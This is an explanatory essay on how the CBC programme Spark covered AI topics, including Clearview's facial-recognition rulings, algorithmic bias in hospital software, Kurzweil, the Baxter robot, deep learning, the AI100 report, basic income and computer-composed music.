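In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview had carried out "mass surveillance". Clearview argued that the photos were public, but the commissioners answered that people who post a picture online have not agreed to join a police line-up. Clearview had already left the Canadian market, but it refused to delete the images it had collected. In June the federal commissioner also found that the RCMP had broken the law by using the service.

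The three provinces then ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of their residents and to delete those it had, and the company went to court. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025, an Alberta judge agreed that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview but ruled that its narrow exception for publicly available information restricted free expression too much. Police remain interested in the technology. *Faces in the crowd* (Hirsch, 2026) reported that Edmonton's police have tested body cameras with facial recognition, the first pilot of its kind in Canada.

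### Is software easier to correct than people?

In a review posted on Apple Podcasts on 9 January 2023, a listener called Spark interesting but naive, with a "strong left tilt". The listener also complained that an episode on bias in machine learning had presented the software as racist and left out how much easier software is to correct than people. An employer can hide racist reasons for rejecting applicants, the listener argued, but anyone can "throw data at a machine and see the results". The review doesn't name the episode, so it may not have been "Oh, algorithms".

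The economist Sendhil Mullainathan had already made this argument in *The New York Times* in 2019. Years before, he and Marianne Bertrand had tested employers for racism by sending out nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with names common among either white or Black Americans. The study took months. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls, but the study couldn't make any employer less prejudiced.

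Mullainathan had also worked with Ziad Obermeyer and others on software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted what each patient would cost and treated that as a measure of how sick they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also showed that retraining the software to predict health instead of cost would remove most of the bias, a fix that isn't available for a biased employer.

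The listener's "anyone" is too broad, though. Obermeyer and Mullainathan could find the fault because they had the patients' scores, records and race. An applicant refused by the lender in the invented city has none of this information. Auditing algorithms was still very new when O'Neil gave her podcast interview, and she thought governments might have to regulate the industry. Software is easier to correct when outsiders can examine it, but a company that profits from a biased system may have little reason to let them.

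Abebe's segment partly counters the charge of one-sidedness, because Spark gave a third of the line-up of "Oh, algorithms" to a researcher who uses machine learning to help people. It doesn't address the listener's narrower point that Spark neglected to mention that engineers can repair existing software. None of the three subjects in the description is about repairs.

The argument is weakest for facial recognition. Engineers can reduce the errors by adding more faces to the training data, but Buolamwini, whose research helped make those errors widely known, told PRINT's *Design Matters* that "accurate systems can be abused". Even if Clearview's software never made a mistake, the company would still have billions of photos of people who hadn't agreed to be included, and police could identify them more easily.

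## How did Spark cover deep learning, robots and automated work?

Spark covered robots and artificial intelligence in an episode from late 2012. The guests included Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who wanted to build machines that think like people, and Scott Eckert, who ran a company that sold a robot for packing boxes. Digital Podcast also lists guests on e-reader design, start-ups and strangers who help each other. The date is an estimate based on the order of the feed and the publication of Kurzweil's book that November.

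### Kurzweil's layers

Kurzweil's book, *How to Create a Mind*, dealt with the neocortex, a layered part of the brain found only in mammals. He told Young that it repeats one procedure throughout, recognising patterns, according to CBC Radio's *Building a better brain, Ray Kurzweil on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015), a later repost of the programme's text. The recognisers form a hierarchy. One near the bottom might respond to a short horizontal line, one above it to the capital letter A, another to a word, and one much higher up to irony. Kurzweil put the total at 300 million and asked "Why not a billion?", because he thought people could use more.

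CBC's text also raises whether a machine modelled on the brain would copy human flaws. Kurzweil answered that imperfection is part of taking on broader challenges, and that one limit of the brain is its capacity. His answer mostly avoids the question, because a system with three times as many recognisers could still learn a prejudice, perhaps more thoroughly.

Kurzweil also said that animals without a neocortex can't think hierarchically. Crows are a difficult case for this claim because they have no layered neocortex, yet some use a short stick to reach a longer one and then use that to reach food. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected in *The New York Review of Books* in 2013 that people also think about things that aren't in front of them, which doesn't look like recognition. Kurzweil's book partly addresses this objection by proposing that signals travel down the hierarchy as well as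 up.

In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013) that he had "consistently said 2029" when predicting a working artificial brain. He added that people's remaining advantage was emotional intelligence. As of late 2026, it is too early to judge the forecast.

### A robot that workers could teach

Eckert was chief executive of Rethink Robotics, a Boston company started by Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum. Its first product, Baxter, was a person-sized robot with two arms. According to MIT News, any worker could program it by moving those arms. To teach it to pack a part, for example, a worker would guide its hand to the part, show it where to grip, guide the hand to the box and have it let go. Baxter then repeated the task. Rethink's engineers had already programmed the general behaviour, so the worker only had to supply the details of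 the task.

This was meant to let robots do work that older ones couldn't do economically. Eckert said in GE's *Meet Sawyer, the One-Armed Collaborative Robot* (2015) that about 90% of manufacturing tasks still involved no automation. Typical industrial robots were expensive, needed safety cages and a programmer, and were hard to switch to another task.

Brooks argued in an interview with GE that Baxter wasn't a threat to jobs. He said nobody hopes their child will make the same hand movement every 30 seconds for 50 years, and factories couldn't find young people to do it. He also described a line worker in Pennsylvania who had become the factory's Baxter expert. The argument is reasonable for jobs that nobody wants, but it offers little to a 55-year-old packer who has one of those jobs and needs the wages. One worker's new role doesn't show what happened to the others on the line. Spark's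 listing gives Eckert's subject only as "Baxter and the future of robotics", so it is unclear whether Young asked him about any of this. Sales of the robots were disappointing, and Rethink closed in October 2018.

Earlier in 2012, Young had interviewed Ivan Bowman, who lived in Halifax while his colleagues were in Waterloo, Ontario. Bowman drove a robot around their office from home to talk to them. The robot helped him keep his job and did none of his work, so whether a robot threatens a job depends on what it does.

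### Deep learning

*Deep learning* is machine learning with artificial neural networks of many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment. If a unit receives 0.8 and 0.5 and has weights of 0.5 and 0.2, its output is 0.5. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.5, and the training software might raise each weight by a tenth of the error times that weight's input. The weights become 0.54 and 0.225, and the output rises to about 0.54. In a network with many layers, the software works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then repeats the correction over a huge number of examples.

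The layers resemble Kurzweil's hierarchy, since the early ones often come to detect edges and the later ones whole objects. Engineers needed a lot of labelled examples and fast computers, but they didn't have to reverse-engineer the brain first.

The method broke through in the same autumn as Kurzweil's interview. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had started an annual contest in which programs identified objects in photos they had not been trained on. Two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in 2012. "They did much better than the existing technology," their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton recalls in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. The network's five guesses included the right label for about 85% of the photos, compared with 74% for the runner-up.

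Spark was also made in Toronto, but none of its accessible descriptions from that time mentions the result. They also don't show an item about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Maclean's interviewed Hinton about AlphaGo in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*.

Spark came closest to covering language models in episode 351, probably from spring 2017. Digital Podcast describes the episode as covering "bots that develop their own language", which may refer to research that OpenAI published in March 2017. In that research, programs had to cooperate in a simple simulated world, for instance by getting another program to go to a particular spot. They could send each other symbols that had no meaning at first, and over many rounds of training they came to use certain symbols consistently for places and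 actions. Language models instead learn by predicting the next word in text that people have written.

Other descriptions from about 2017 mostly cover uses of the technology. In that part of the feed, Digital Podcast lists items on software that answers e-mail, rescuers who use AI to search social media after a disaster, and why the world wasn't ready for robot lawyers. One item is about how machine learning can make sense of unusual data, which is closer to how the technology works. Spark probably covered the subject more than the surviving texts show, though. The description on TuneIn of an April 2024 episode, "Hitting the AI wall", begins "We've long talked about the data-driven turn in AI" and credits deep learning with everything from image recognition to ChatGPT.

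### The Canadian laboratories

Canada was an unusually good place to cover this subject. *Canada's AI explosion* (McBride, Mouallem and Semeniuk, 2018) pointed out that two of the three researchers known as the founders of deep learning worked there, Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Richard Sutton in Edmonton was a leader in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. DeepMind used both methods in AlphaGo.

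No accessible record lists any of the three as a guest on Spark. Bengio's list of several hundred press items from 2007 to January 2021 doesn't mention the programme. Two entries are listed only as "CBC Radio", one from June 2017 about AI changing life and one from April 2020 about using phone data against the coronavirus. Hinton's University of Toronto page includes a 2015 interview with another CBC programme, The Current.

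These gaps are weak evidence that Spark's team missed all three, because Hinton's list is short and leans towards television, and most of Spark's descriptions name no guests. If the team did miss them, that would fit Young's admission in 2012 that it sometimes overlooked what was happening in Canada.

### A hundred-year study

In 2016, probably in September, Spark ran a segment on AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The study, based at Stanford University, grew out of a meeting that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz convened in 2009, according to HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines*. A new panel of experts is supposed to report about every five years. Digital Podcast's only description of the segment is that AI100 "takes a long view on artificial intelligence research". The episode also covered vending machines in video games, millennials'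 money, the banks and gold.

The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, had just come out. According to UBC Computer Science (2018), Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia co-wrote it, and his colleague Alan Mackworth sat on the committee that commissioned it. Spark could therefore have found a guest in Canada. The report is narrower than the study's name suggests, since the panel looked only at North American cities up to 2030, according to a summary by the blogger dpmerrell (2016).

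The panel saw no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Nobody had built a machine that could sustain its own long-term goals, and the panel didn't expect anyone to do so in the near future. Its assessment is of little use for judging the much more capable systems that Brian Christian discussed in his book four years later.

The panel was more concerned about jobs. It expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term and to create new kinds of work, but warned that the new jobs were harder to imagine than the ones people would lose. It also thought societies should already be debating how to share the wealth AI produces, and mentioned a guaranteed basic income as a longer-term possibility.

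In a later episode, apparently from 2017, Spark asked whether listeners would "soon welcome our robot overlords" or whether AI was "much more benign". Neither option covers the panel's worry about jobs, because even a perfectly obedient machine can put someone out of work.

### Who gets the gains?

Judging by the feed, Spark discussed a proposal for shorter workdays the week before the AI100 segment. An item on experiments with guaranteed basic income appears a few entries earlier.

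Suppose 40 people in a warehouse each work eight hours a day, and a new machine takes over 80 of their 320 hours. The owner can dismiss ten people and keep the other 30 on eight hours, or keep all 40 on six. The six-hour day costs each worker a quarter of their pay if the hourly wage stays the same. If the daily wage stays the same, the owner saves nothing on wages and still has to pay for the machine. Predicting what the machine can do isn't enough to decide which of these should happen.

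Some employers in Sweden had tried the six-hour day. In October, Dwyer (2016) reported in *Six-hour workday boosts productivity, worker satisfaction* that staff were more productive and satisfied and took less time off. Some companies also said their revenue had gone up. The results depend on the work. Desk workers may finish the same tasks in less time, but a care home needs staff around the clock, and Gothenburg hired about 17 extra people when it shortened the shifts at one. That is expensive for the city, but it spreads the work among more people.

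Canada tested a basic income in Dauphin, Manitoba, in the 1970s. A single person there could get $1,255 a year without working, according to *Precarious Work, Technological Advances Drive Basic Income Interest* (The Canadian Press, 2016). The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so taking a job always left people better off. For example, someone who earned $1,000 still received $755 in payments, for a total of $1,755.

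Automation is only one reason to want a basic income. Hugh Segal, a conservative former senator, designed a later trial in Ontario and hoped it would simplify benefits and reduce the costs of poverty, such as crime and poor health. MIT Technology Review's *Future of Work* explained that Silicon Valley investors, including Sam Altman, were paying for trials because they expected machines to take over a lot of work. In 2018, a new Ontario government announced that it would end the province's trial before researchers could get full results.

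It is unclear from Spark's descriptions which of these reasons the show discussed. Nothing in them indicates that Young linked either proposal to robots, though a regular listener could have made the connection. The basic income item shared its episode with items on connected bikes, playgrounds and messaging apps.

In 2016 Spark had at least raised the question of how to share work and income, but by 2017 the emphasis in its published texts seems to have moved to preparing for automation. One item covered what Canadian workers could expect from automation, and a whole episode was about how to prepare young people for work that is "constantly evolving". Both take the change as given and focus on how people should adapt to it.

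### Music by computers

The episode after the AI100 segment had an item on "music by computers". Spark had already covered the subject in a programme about the composer David Cope, which McCracken's blog post *Emily Howell* described, probably around 2010. In the 1980s, Cope began working on software called Experiments in Musical Intelligence. The software cut a composer's scores into short fragments and recorded which notes followed each one. It could then build a new work in the composer's style by repeatedly replacing the next fragment with another that began on the same notes, perhaps from a different piece.

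Cope's later program, Emily Howell, had its own style and changed its music in response to a user's preferences. McCracken thought of the first program's output as a kind of alternate past, and reported that some critics accused Cope of destroying the last human element in composition while others praised his ingenuity. But Cope had written the software and a person still judged the results, so people remained part of the process.

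Session musicians and composers of background music have the more practical worry that clients will stop paying them. Spark covered AI and intellectual property in 2017, but the description doesn't show whether the coverage included music.

### Looking back in 2024

On 24 May 2024, a month before its last new episode, Spark broadcast "The First Time We Covered ...", in which Young returned to the programme's first items on AI, social media and virtual work. The TuneIn description doesn't name the segments or include her comments on them, and no fuller account is accessible. The AI segment may have been about Cory Kidd's sociable robot for people trying to lose weight, since the blog was already posting an update on it in December 2007.
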